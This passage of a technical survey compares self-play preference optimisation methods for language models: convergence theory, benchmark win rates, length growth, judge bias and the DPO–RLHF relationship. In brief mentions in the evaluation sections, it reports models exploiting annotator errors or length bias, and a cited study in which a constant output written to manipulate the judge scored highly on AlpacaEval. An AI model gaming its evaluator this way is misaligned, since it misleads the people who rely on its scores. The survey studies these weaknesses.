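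In the A, B, C game with τ = 0.1, the first three solutions are (0.43, 0.15, 0.42), (0.38, 0.09, 0.52) and (0.31, 0.09, 0.60). Their KL divergences from the Nash policy are 0.054, 0.027 and 0.014, down from 0.143 for the uniform policy. The drawback is that each new anchor requires solving a whole game.

In practice nobody can tell when a language model has solved one of these games, so the method replaces the anchor after a fixed number of steps. It also uses the anchor as the opponent, so between replacements the policy maximises its win rate against a frozen copy, minus a penalty for moving away from that copy. The exact solution of this problem is the shared update with η equal to the penalty, and that update cycles. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) also classifies the practical method as the ordinary update with several policy steps per round.

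The experiments show that moving the reference helps, but not that the theory correctly explains why. Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety prompts and measured harm with a separate cost model, where lower scores are safer. On one test set, the score fell from 6.4 to −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4 over three rounds of self-play. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play reached only −4.2. Keeping the reference fixed also gave worse results, as the theory predicts. But a fixed reference holds the model near its unsafe starting point, so a moving one could help on this task even if preferences contained no cycle.

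The gains on general ability were small. Four rounds raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average on six benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0.

### Looking ahead before each step

The update circles because it responds to the opponent's present policy, and the opponent then moves. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, first take a trial step and then use the trial policy as the opponent for the real one:

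π_trial(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 − τ/η) · π_ref(y|x)^(τ/η) · exp( P(y ≻ π_t)/η ),

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 − τ/η) · π_ref(y|x)^(τ/η) · exp( P(y ≻ π_trial)/η ).

Both steps start from π_t and differ only in the opponent. Close to the Nash policy of the A, B, C game, with η = 0.5 and no penalty, an ordinary step increases the distance from that policy by about 2.3%, while a look-ahead step reduces it by about 2.2%. The look-ahead step needs a second set of win rates for every update, so each round takes about twice as many comparisons.

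Optimistic methods avoid the second set by using the previous round's win rates to predict the next round's. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) applies this idea to preference games and proves that it converges faster than the ordinary update, though only for the average policy.

Theorists measure progress by the duality gap, which in a symmetric game without penalties is twice the amount by which the best reply's win rate exceeds 50%. The policy at round 35 has a gap of 0.38. According to Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the average policy of SPO or SPPO needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to reduce the gap to ε. The average policy of the optimistic method needs on the order of 1/ε rounds, as does the latest policy of EGPO. For a gap of 0.01, that is about 100 rounds instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

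### RSPO: a separate regulariser

Nash-MD builds its KL penalty into the way it samples opponents, which makes other penalties hard to use. RSPO leaves the SPPO loss unchanged and adds a term:

L_RSPO = L_SPPO + λ · R(π, π_ref).

Tang and colleagues compare several choices of R. Reverse KL, KL( π ‖ π_ref ), is the penalty used so far in RLHF. Forward KL swaps the two policies, so it mainly penalises the new policy for giving low probability to answers that the reference gives. The chi-squared divergence penalises large probability ratios more heavily than reverse KL. The latest policy converges to the Nash policy of the penalised game if R meets a convexity condition. Reverse KL and chi-squared meet this condition, but forward KL does not.

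In the first experiment, SPPO ran for nine rounds on Mistral 7B without a regulariser, with PairRM as the annotator. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked at 29.2% in the third round, fell to 22.9% by the eighth and recovered slightly to 24.5% in the ninth. Average answer length rose from 1,802 characters in the first round to 3,402 in the ninth.

The next table compares regularisers after three rounds. Self-BLEU measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so a lower score means more variety.

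| Regulariser | LC win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.4% | 0.714 |

Reverse KL accounts for most of the gain. On its own, stronger forward KL shortened Mistral's answers and lowered its raw win rate. Combining forward and reverse KL produced answers of 2,286 characters, slightly longer than SPPO's 2,163. On Llama 3 8B, reverse KL raised the LC win rate from 38.8% to 43.7% but lengthened answers from 2,066 to 2,504 characters. Forward KL with λ = 0.1 lowered the LC win rate to 36.6% and shortened answers to 1,948 characters. The gain on Gemma 2 2B was only 1.3 points.

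These comparisons are somewhat biased towards RSPO, because Tang and colleagues tuned its regulariser for each base model but ran SPPO with its default settings. Tuning affects the results, since lowering the forward-KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the combined method's result on Mistral from 35.4% to 32.2%.

Tang and colleagues attribute the later decline of unregularised SPPO to over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits errors in the small PairRM model. The steady growth in response length fits that explanation, and the decline does not look like circling. Using PairRM to compare each checkpoint with all earlier ones would help to tell the two problems apart. If the policy were circling, some later checkpoints would lose to much earlier ones in these comparisons.

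### Answers that the model never samples

All these convergence results assume that the algorithm can obtain the win rate of every answer. In training, the policy learns only about sampled answers, which is a serious problem when the penalty is weak.

Suppose a prompt has one excellent answer that always beats the ordinary ones, while ordinary answers split evenly against each other. The excellent answer's win rate is then 0.5 higher than an ordinary answer's against any opponent. The solution of the penalised game therefore multiplies its odds under the reference policy by exp(0.5/τ), which is 72 billion when τ = 0.02. An answer that the reference policy gives once in a billion samples would appear 98.6% of the time in the solution, but a model sampling from itself would probably need hundreds of millions of samples to find it.

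*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that INPO can fail in this way. It constructs a game in which INPO's duality gap stays above a constant, with high probability, until the number of samples reaches the order of exp(1/(4τ)). This is about 150 for τ = 0.05, 270,000 for τ = 0.02 and 72 billion for τ = 0.01. This is a worst case, and a good supervised starting model makes such extreme rarity less likely.

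Their own algorithm, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), removes the exponential term. Each round has three steps.

1. **Collect data.** The algorithm pairs answers from an earlier policy with answers from a separate explorer policy and estimates each answer's win rate against the current policy.
2. **Update cautiously.** The new policy fits differences in win rate, as DNO does. An added likelihood term on fresh answers from the previous policy keeps the new one close to it.
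3. **Choose the next explorer.** The algorithm looks for a sampling policy under which the new policy disagrees strongly with some alternative, relative to how well the data collected so far can tell the two apart.

In the third step, the explorer tries answers about which the data provides little information, even if the current policy would almost never write them. Looking for high rewards would not be enough, since a policy in a game must also hold up against opponents it has not yet faced.

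The proof assumes a finite set of policies that contains the reference policy, the Nash policy and the exact next update from any policy not already close to the Nash policy. It also assumes that log-probability ratios between policies stay below a constant divided by τ. The guarantee covers either the best policy found or a random mixture of all the policies found, and picking out the best one requires knowing its duality gap. The algorithm also re-estimates the win rates of all stored answers in every round, so round 100 alone takes about a million comparisons.

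Choosing the explorer exactly is impractical for a language model, so Nan and colleagues tested a simplified version, DENPO, which keeps the likelihood term and approximates the search for an opponent. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds with different values of η (smaller values mean larger steps), repeating each run three times.

| η | AlpacaEval LC, INPO | AlpacaEval LC, DENPO | Arena-Hard, INPO | Arena-Hard, DENPO |
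|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| 0.00375 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| 0.0019 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 51.4 |
| 0.0009 | 26.8 | 47.9 | 17.7 | 55.1 |

At INPO's default setting, the first row, exploration brought no benefit. DENPO's advantage is that it tolerates steps large enough to push INPO below the untrained model, which scored 28.6 and 36.4. With each method at its best setting, DENPO leads by 2.1 and 4.3 points, with standard deviations of up to about two points between runs. The likelihood term might account for much of DENPO's advantage, since the same kind of term stopped group losses from ruining models in the GroupDPO study. The annotator was a reward model that gives each answer a single score, so its preferences contained no cycles.

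### What fails for a neural network

Most of the convergence proofs treat the policy as a table with a separate adjustable number for every prompt and answer. In a neural network, an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of other answers, including answers to other prompts. The network may be unable to represent the exact next policy, in which case these proofs no longer apply.

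Many methods also define each new policy as the exact minimum of a loss. Zhou and colleagues point out that, in practice, training takes only a few gradient steps towards that minimum, so the remaining error carries over into the next round. They show that their update is equivalent to a single gradient step on an online version of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. This removes the inner minimisation but not the problem of shared parameters.

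Estimating win rates from a few samples adds noise, and EGPO's latest policy is then guaranteed to converge only to within a certain distance of the solution. The bound on that distance is proportional to the variance of the noise and inversely proportional to the square of the penalty, so halving the penalty can quadruple the bound. Zhou and colleagues list no comparable result for the other methods they review.

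INPO's last-iterate guarantee needs one more assumption, that no answer's log-probability ever moves more than B from its value under the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues note that nobody has verified this and that it would be hard to enforce. Even if it holds, the bound that Zhang and colleagues prove is loose:

KL( π_Nash ‖ π_T ) ≤ 32 C² / ( τ² (T + 1) ), where C is the larger of Bτ and 1.

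Here π_Nash solves the penalised game. With τ = 0.1, the right-hand side is at least 3,200/(T + 1), so it stays above 1 for more than 3,000 rounds, while experiments with language models typically stop after three or four. None of these theorems guarantees that the deployed checkpoint of a real fine-tuned model is close to a Nash policy.

### More than two players

A policy that trains against one opponent may adapt too closely to it. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train each policy against several others. The update starts from the geometric mean of the opponents' probabilities and uses the average win rate against them. In practice the opponents are earlier versions of the same model, and averaging over more comparisons may make training steadier.

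The theoretical guarantee covers only the average policy, and only if all players share one preference function. Wu and colleagues also describe a version with several preference sources, but they have no guarantee for it. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* adds that the two-player Nash policy is already an equilibrium of the shared-preference game, because each player's score is an average of two-player win rates. Extra opponents may therefore make training easier, but they don't define a better target.

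The multiplayer game in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, where a player's answer must beat those of all k opponents at once, does change the target. The equilibrium suits a system that draws k answers and lets the user choose. For any single competing answer, the probability that the user likes one of the k answers at least as much is at least k/(k + 1).

Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y and the rest prefer Y. The two-player Nash policy always answers X, so drawing more answers never helps the other 40%. When two answers are drawn (k = 2), the equilibrium policy answers X 55% of the time. Two draws from it lose only 12% of the time to a competitor that always answers X, and equally rarely to one that always answers Y.

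Finding such an equilibrium is harder. The paper notes that self-play has no general convergence guarantee in these games with more than two players, but it proves some partial results. If gradient-based training converges, it converges to an equilibrium. Choosing at random among stored past policies comes within ε of the k/(k + 1) guarantee after on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Last-iterate convergence is possible when the competitor also draws independent answers from a single policy, because the problem then reduces to a two-player game. These results are theoretical, and the paper leaves tests on language models to future work.

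### Solving the game when a prompt arrives

The average policy is impractical because each policy is a whole language model. But if the game contains only a few answers to one prompt, a policy is a short list of probabilities, and averaging takes almost no compute. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) use this in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* to avoid training.

Their first method, Best-of-Nash, draws N answers from an existing model and uses a preference model to compare every pair. It then solves a linear program to find the Nash probabilities for this small game, and picks an answer at random with those probabilities. For candidates A, B and C, the probabilities would be exactly 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated optimistic updates and returns their average.

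The computation moves from training to use, where 16 candidates require 120 comparisons for every prompt and 64 require 2,016. Both methods clearly improved on the base model on three preference datasets, and they matched the win rate of fine-tuned models on a summarisation task.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap of Best-of-Nash is at most 3 · ε · C, given enough candidates. Here ε is the typical error of the preference model on pairs from the base model. C measures how well the base model covers the possible answers, and they define it as one divided by the probability of the rarest answer. For three equally likely answers and an error of 0.05, the bound is 0.45 and requires 45 samples. For a real language model, the rarest answer is so improbable that the bound is too large to be useful. They also prove that no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor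 in the worst case, so solving the game at inference time still requires sampling good answers.

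## How much self-play gains in experiments, and how far to trust the measurements

The convergence theorems concern a policy that no opponent beats on average. Experiments instead measure how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of one fixed baseline model, usually after three rounds of training.

### The original reports

The best-known results date from 2024, when Wu and colleagues tested SPPO, Rosset and colleagues tested DNO, and Zhang and colleagues tested INPO. All three groups reported length-controlled (LC) win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

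| Method | Starting model | Annotator | Rounds | LC before | LC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | PairRM (0.4B) | 3 | 17.1% | 28.5% |
| SPPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | PairRM (0.4B) | 3 | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| DNO | Orca-2.5 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 3 | 10.8% | 22.6% |
| DNO, ten times the prompts | Orca-2.5 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 10.8% | 33.1% |
| INPO | Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | Bradley–Terry reward model | 3 | 16.0% | 37.6% |
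| INPO | Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | Preference model | 3 | 16.0% | 42.6% |

These scores were high for small models in 2024. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 34.4% and Claude 3 Opus 40.5%. The DNO paper's abstract reports a gain of 26 points, from 7% to 33%, but the 7% is the starting model's raw win rate. With length control applied to both scores, the gain is 22 points.

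### A one-round method with a higher score

A simpler method from the same year scored higher than all of these. *SimPO* (2024) trains once on pairs, like DPO, but removes the reference policy. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out, SimPO's reward is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and the preferred answer has to lead by a margin γ:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

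where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Suppose the preferred answer has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −40, and the rejected one has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −24. The preferred answer is less likely as a whole but more likely per token, with an average of −1.0 against −1.2. With β = 10 and γ = 1, the rewards are −10 and −12 and the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. Dividing by length means that an answer doesn't lose reward just for containing more tokens.

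According to Tsai and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with SimPO and no self-play reached 44.7% on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard. That is 2.1 points above INPO's best result.

This lead doesn't show that SimPO is the better algorithm, because SimPO started from a model that Meta had already trained on preferences, whereas INPO started from one with supervised fine-tuning only. Scores for the same model before any further training also vary between papers. Llama 3 8B Instruct has an LC win rate of 22.9% in the SPPO paper and 24.8% in the INPO paper, a difference almost as large as SimPO's lead.

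Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *LSC-DPO* how much the starting point matters. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on conversations and then applied several one-round methods. The model scored 6.8% before preference training, 19.2% after DPO and only 19.7% after SimPO. On Qwen3 8B the order reversed, with 17.2% for DPO and 16.8% for SimPO.

A single setting, β, can matter even more. DPO's 19.2% came with β = 0.01. The score fell to 10.4% at 0.05, 8.7% at the common value of 0.1, and 6.6% at 0.8, which was slightly below the starting model's score. A new method can therefore appear ten points better than DPO because of how its developers tuned the DPO baseline.

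### Comparisons within one study

Comparisons that share a starting model, prompts and annotator are more informative. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with three different losses, using PairRM as the annotator. They chose the settings for each loss based on PairRM's preferences on a separate set of prompts.

| Round | Iterated DPO | Iterated IPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% | 23.8% | 24.8% |
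| 2 | 24.2% | 21.1% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 22.3% | 20.1% | 28.5% |

The losses performed almost equally after one round, and SPPO gained its advantage by continuing to improve. But Snorkel AI had already released a model that scored 26.4% after three rounds of DPO from the same starting model, also using PairRM. Against this baseline, SPPO's lead shrinks from 6.2 points to 2.1, although Snorkel's model also wrote longer answers, averaging 2,736 characters to SPPO's 2,163.

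Estimating each win rate from all five samples contributed little to SPPO's results. When Wu and colleagues used only the two answers in the training pair, the third-round score was still 28.3%.

INPO's lead is larger. Zhang and colleagues compared it with iterated DPO and SPPO from the same fine-tuned model:

| Training | Annotator | AlpacaEval LC | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.0% | 10.2% |
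| Iterated DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterated DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

When both used the same annotator, INPO beat iterated DPO by 9 to 14 points on AlpacaEval. The penalty for moving away from the original reference policy explains only a little of this gap, because INPO without it still scored 41.6% with the preference model and 35.4% with the reward model. The squared loss and its fixed target may explain the rest, but so may differences in tuning.

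DNO gained less over one-round training. On the standard set of prompts, it reached 22.6%, about three points above the 19.5% of Rosset and colleagues' offline DPO baseline.

### An independent test of DNO

In November 2026 Tsai and colleagues published a re-implementation of practical DNO, using experiments from 2024. GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated all the candidates and judged the finished models. The evaluation used two opponents, GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-0613, so the scores are not comparable with those above. The table gives LC win rates.

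| Model | Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4-0613 | Mistral 7B against GPT-4o | Mistral 7B against GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 49.6% | 6.8% | 18.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.7% | 50.9% | 5.4% | 14.8% |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 66.4% | 7.1% | 23.3% |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 61.4% | 9.9% | 33.6% |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 64.9% | 13.6% | 38.7% |
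| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 70.2% | 18.4% | 38.2% |
| Larger model, same family | 41.4% | 55.2% | 23.1% | 41.8% |

DNO clearly improved both models, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama finished above the 70-billion-parameter version. But DNO's lead over offline DPO depended on the opponent. With Llama, the lead was 8.3 points against GPT-4o but only 3.8 against GPT-4-0613, where offline DPO also beat the first two rounds of DNO.

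The comparison between DNO and the offline baseline doesn't isolate the effect of training in rounds, because the baseline had worse data as well as fewer rounds. It used the answers supplied with UltraFeedback, which came from models available in 2023, while DNO used new samples and answers from GPT-4o.

Tsai and colleagues then removed parts of the method in separate runs on Llama. Both win rates in the next table are against GPT-4o, and the raw win rate is not corrected for length.

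| Variant | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher's answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always preferred, as in SPIN | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's answer won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| Fine-tuned start, old pairs reused | 44.9% | 45.1% | 4,342 |
| Fine-tuned start, no old pairs | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

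Every removal lowered the LC score by between 6 and 10 points. Removing the teacher's answers lowered the raw score by only 0.9 points, and the SPIN-style rule did not lower it. Reusing old pairs has the most consistent support, because dropping them lowered both scores against both opponents. Tsai and colleagues did not check whether the model trained without them returned to earlier mistakes.

The number of answers sampled per prompt mattered much less. With one, three, five and seven answers, the LC win rates were 44.9%, 46.0%, 43.9% and 44.2%. The run with one answer used 6,733 training pairs and the run with five used 68,524, so ten times as much data brought no visible benefit. Requiring a larger gap between the two ratings also made little difference. The scores stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% as the minimum gap rose from one point to five, although the number of pairs fell from 148,764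 to 1,815.

### Self-play or a stronger teacher

DNO's student learns from both GPT-4o's answers and its ratings. Without the answers, the student's LC score was 37.0%, the same as offline DPO's in the main experiments. The match may be a coincidence, because the two runs used different data and amounts of training.

Removing the teacher's answers eliminated 57% of the full method's gain over the starting model in length-controlled win rate, but 14% of its gain in raw win rate. How much the teacher's answers matter therefore depends heavily on whether the length correction is right.

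Replacing GPT-4o as the annotator gives some evidence about how much the gains depend on its ratings. With Llama 3.1 70B as the annotator, the 8B model kept 62% of the LC gain it made with GPT-4o. With Mistral Large, Mistral 7B kept 82%. Both annotators are much larger than their students, and Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs.

Copying a strong teacher does not explain all of DNO's gain. When Rosset and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model on preferred answers from GPT-4 Turbo, its LC win rate rose only from 10.8% to 11.6%, whereas DNO reached 22.6% with the same teacher. However, Tsai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others in which supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers beat the AI-feedback pipelines it examined. Those pipelines had used a weaker model for the demonstrations than for the feedback, which made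 the feedback stage look more useful.

SPPO shows that the loop can work without a strong language model as the teacher. It uses PairRM, a small model that writes no answers but still brings in outside information, because its developers trained it on human preferences. PairRM can also provide nearly half of SPPO's gain without any training of the policy. When Wu and colleagues had the original Mistral model write 16 answers and used PairRM to pick the best, the LC win rate rose from 17.1% to 22.5%. The advantage of training is that the final model needs to write only one answer.

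Measuring what the rounds themselves add requires keeping the teacher, the ratings and the amount of training fixed. Rosset and colleagues came close to this by shuffling the pairs from all three rounds of DNO and training the initial model on them for one pass. This model scored 18.6%, four points below ordinary DNO, which suggests that the order of training matters. But on MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, it scored higher than ordinary DNO, with 7.70 out of 10 against 7.48. Tsai and colleagues propose a simpler control, which they did not run, of offline DPO on the first round's pairs with as many updates as the full method.

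### What three rounds cost

Tsai and colleagues made about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o for 63,967 prompts, roughly half to write the teacher's answers and half to rate the candidates. In each round, generating answers took three to four hours, rating them about two, and training six to eight. The whole run took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs, even though the training updated only small adapter matrices instead of the full model.

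For comparison, each of Qu and colleagues' one-round runs on UltraFeedback finished within two hours on four newer H200 processors, using existing answers and labels. The results for different sample counts suggest that DNO could need much less compute, since using one answer per prompt would shorten both generation and training.

Mistakes in the ratings can add to the work of training in repeated rounds. According to Rosset and colleagues, the only remedy is to return to the round where the mistake began, and each round of their largest run used about 100,000 prompts.

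### Answers that keep getting longer

Llama's average answer grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters in Tsai and colleagues' main run, and Mistral's grew to more than five times its original length. With Mistral Large as the annotator, Mistral's answers averaged 8,264 characters after a single round. Answers grew even though conciseness counted in the ratings.

Some of the extra length may be text that no user would want. About 5% of Llama's final answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit. Mistral's second-round model averaged 2,951 characters on training prompts, where it sampled with some randomness, but 5,365 on AlpacaEval, where it almost always chose the most likely token. The prompts differ, but models also tend to repeat themselves when they choose tokens this way, so someone should check the long answers for repetition.

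Self-play does not always make answers much longer. SPPO lengthened Llama 3 8B's answers by only 9% while raising its length-controlled win rate by 16 points. In Rosset and colleagues' runs, answers to training prompts grew from 162 to 671 words after the first round but fell back to 361 after the second.

Tsai and colleagues did not validate the LC win rate's length correction for such long answers. The correction can also treat models with similar average lengths very differently. It raised the score of the run with three samples per prompt by 4.6 points and lowered that of the run without the teacher's answers by 3.9, though the two runs averaged 2,700 and 2,648 characters respectively. Comparing answers of similar length directly would show whether the correction is reasonable.

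### The same model as teacher, judge and opponent

In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, GPT-4o's answers were preferred in 23% to 67% of each round's new pairs. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained model's answers were better than its own. A model that learns to write like GPT-4o may therefore score well even if its answers are no more useful. The original DNO experiments had the same problem with GPT-4 Turbo.

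Preference leakage is a judge model's tendency to favour models trained on data from itself or a related model. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and others that found an average leakage score of about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the results, and 3% to 9% when the two models only belonged to the same family. These figures come from other experiments, so they cannot simply be subtracted from DNO's win rates.

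The ratings during training can also overstate the model's quality. GPT-4o rated Llama's answers 1.58 points below its own in the first round, level with them in the second and 0.26 points above them in the third. But on AlpacaEval the final Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. GPT-4o's average rating of its own fixed answers also fell from 4.86 to 4.26, perhaps because later rounds had harder prompts or compared those answers with better ones from Llama.

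SPPO and INPO are less exposed to leakage because their annotators were not GPT models, but the choice of judge can still reverse a ranking. PairRM ranked the third-round IPO model above the third-round SPPO model, but SPPO led by more than eight points on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO had exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers.

A high score doesn't even require answering the question. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zheng and others in which a program that always returned the same text, written to manipulate the judge, reached an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The result shows that length control doesn't protect the benchmark from other kinds of manipulation, though nothing suggests that SPPO, DNO or INPO learned to manipulate the judge this way.

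### Single runs and sensitive settings

Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once, so the standard error of their raw win rates (up to 1.9 points) covers only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. AlpacaEval also reports a much smaller error for the LC win rate (at most 0.26 points here), but this describes how well the regression fits and is not a margin of error for comparing models.

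Two of their results suggest that small changes in the set-up matter. They tested different rating gaps using a separate program with a limit on training steps. With the same two-point gap as the full method, the resulting model scored 37.7%, compared with 43.9% in the other ablation runs, a difference about as large as the effect of removing the teacher's answers. Changing the learning rate by a factor of ten moved win rates against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points.

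Limited tuning probably also explains why SPPO failed when Tsai and colleagues tried it. Their version finished at 31.3%, just below the starting model, although Wu and colleagues had reported large gains on two models. Tsai and colleagues had tuned only the learning rate, and they draw no conclusion about SPPO from this result. A developer who tries one of these methods with default settings could easily see no improvement either.

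### Tests with known answers

The self-play methods' results look much more alike on mathematics tests, which need no model judge. The next table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved before and after training.

| Method | Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNO | Orca-2.5 7B | 63.5% | 54.2% |
| SPIN, in the DNO study | Orca-2.5 7B | 63.5% | 44.8% |
| SPPO | Mistral 7B | 41.9% | 42.7% |
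| Iterated DPO, in the SPPO study | Mistral 7B | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| SPPO | Llama 3 8B | 75.9% | 74.9% |
| INPO | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 73.4% | 80.8% |
| Iterated DPO, in the INPO study | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 73.4% | 81.3% |

INPO's 14-point lead over iterated DPO on AlpacaEval shrinks to 1.2 points across six tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. INPO averaged 60.0% on these tests, iterated DPO 58.8% and the starting model 55.5%. On a different set of six tests, SPPO raised Llama 3 8B's average from 68.4% to 70.3%. More than half of this gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

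These methods mainly used general requests for training, so small gains in mathematics don't mean they failed. But DNO's loss of nine points on GSM8K is a real drawback.

### When the judge changes

Arena-Hard's original judge, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, is no longer available from OpenAI, so researchers can't exactly repeat the measurements in the 2024 papers. In October 2026 Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to re-score the models released with SimPO, all of which started from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The table includes CPO, another one-round pairwise method.

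| Preference training | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 9.2% |
| CPO | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| SimPO | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| DPO | 16.3% | 2.3% |
| IPO | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| SLiC | 7.7% | 0.5% |

All eight preference-trained models scored below the model they started from on both versions of the test. The confidence intervals on v0.1 are about two points either way, so chance doesn't explain the larger drops. But on AlpacaEval, Qu and colleagues found that DPO and SimPO nearly tripled the LC win rate of a similar starting model.

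GPT-4.1 may favour a different style from the original judge. Preference training may also have made the models worse at answering hard technical questions, and the original judge could have missed this by giving too much weight to style. Human ratings or questions with checkable answers could separate these explanations.

The re-scoring covered only one-round methods and one starting model, so it doesn't show that self-play models' scores would also fall. But INPO's rise from 10.2% to 37.8% on Arena-Hard was judged by GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Scoring the INPO and SPPO models with a current judge would cost little and would test whether their gains were specific to that judge.

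### Did handling preference cycles help?

None of these experiments separately measured how well self-play handles intransitive preferences, though handling them is the main theoretical reason for treating preferences as a game.

INPO still gained 21.6 points with a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose preferences can't form a cycle. That is 81% of its gain with the preference model, so most of the improvement didn't require intransitive preferences. The other five points could come from handling cycles or from the preference model's greater accuracy on ordinary pairs.

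A cleaner test would use the same preference model to label the data for two training runs. In the first run, the preferred answer in each pair would be the one that the model favours when comparing the two directly. In the second, it would be the one that won more comparisons within its list. Both rules give the same labels when a list contains no cycle, so any consistent difference between the trained models would come from the cycles.

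## When direct methods and RLHF reach the same policy in theory

The experiments so far mostly compare direct methods with each other. DPO's derivation leads to RLHF's optimal policy only under certain assumptions, so whether direct methods can match two-stage RLHF is partly a mathematical question. Dropping the assumptions one at a time shows which method benefits.

### The case where both methods agree

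A reward network's reward class is the set of functions it can represent. DPO minimises the reward model's loss with implicit scores in place of rewards, and these scores must come from a policy in its policy class. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policies if the reward class contains exactly the implicit scores that the policy class can produce. RLHF's reward model and DPO then fit the same function. RLHF's second stage looks for the policy whose implicit scores equal that function, up to a constant for each prompt, and DPO has already found that policy. The result assumes perfect optimisation but holds for any amount of data.

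Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods with unlimited data when the reward and policy classes differ. They define a policy's value as its average true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. If the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy, both methods reach the highest possible value.

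Yang and colleagues treat direct methods and RLHF as equivalent only when RLHF's optimum favours the preferred answer. But this condition determines whether the shared optimum agrees with the majority, not whether the two methods share an optimum.

They also argue that DPO's gradient can become too weak to make the preferred answer as likely as the rejected one. This depends on how much more likely the rejected answer is under the reference model. With β = 0.1 and a reference log-probability gap of −4, a pair's weight in the gradient falls only from 0.50 to 0.40 by the time the two answers are equally likely. With a gap of −40, it falls to 0.02.

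### When a network is too limited

Suppose a prompt has three answers, A, B and C, which the reference policy gives equally often. A and B have a true reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, and β = 1. The best policy gives A and B half the time each and has a value of 11.6.

Now suppose the policy network represents C as halfway between A and B, so C's log-probability is always the average of theirs. The policy can then make C rare only by strongly favouring A over B, or B over A. In this example from Shi and colleagues, neither A nor B can be more than about 55 times as likely as the other.

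RLHF learns the true rewards and looks for the best policy that the network can represent. One such policy gives A 87% of the time, C 12% and B 2%, for a value of 9.9. DPO is instead trained to match the preference percentages. People are evenly split between A and B, so this pulls their scores together, which forces C to the same score. The result is the reference policy, with a value of 8.0.

Collecting new comparisons doesn't help here. Shi and colleagues tried a sampling rule called PILAF, which sometimes draws one answer from a policy pushed further from the reference and the other from a policy pulled back towards it. Online DPO still returned to the reference policy, and the same calculation shows that it also does so when both answers come from the current policy. In general, if the reward class is adequate but the policy class is not, RLHF is at least as good as DPO because it finds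 the best policy in the class.

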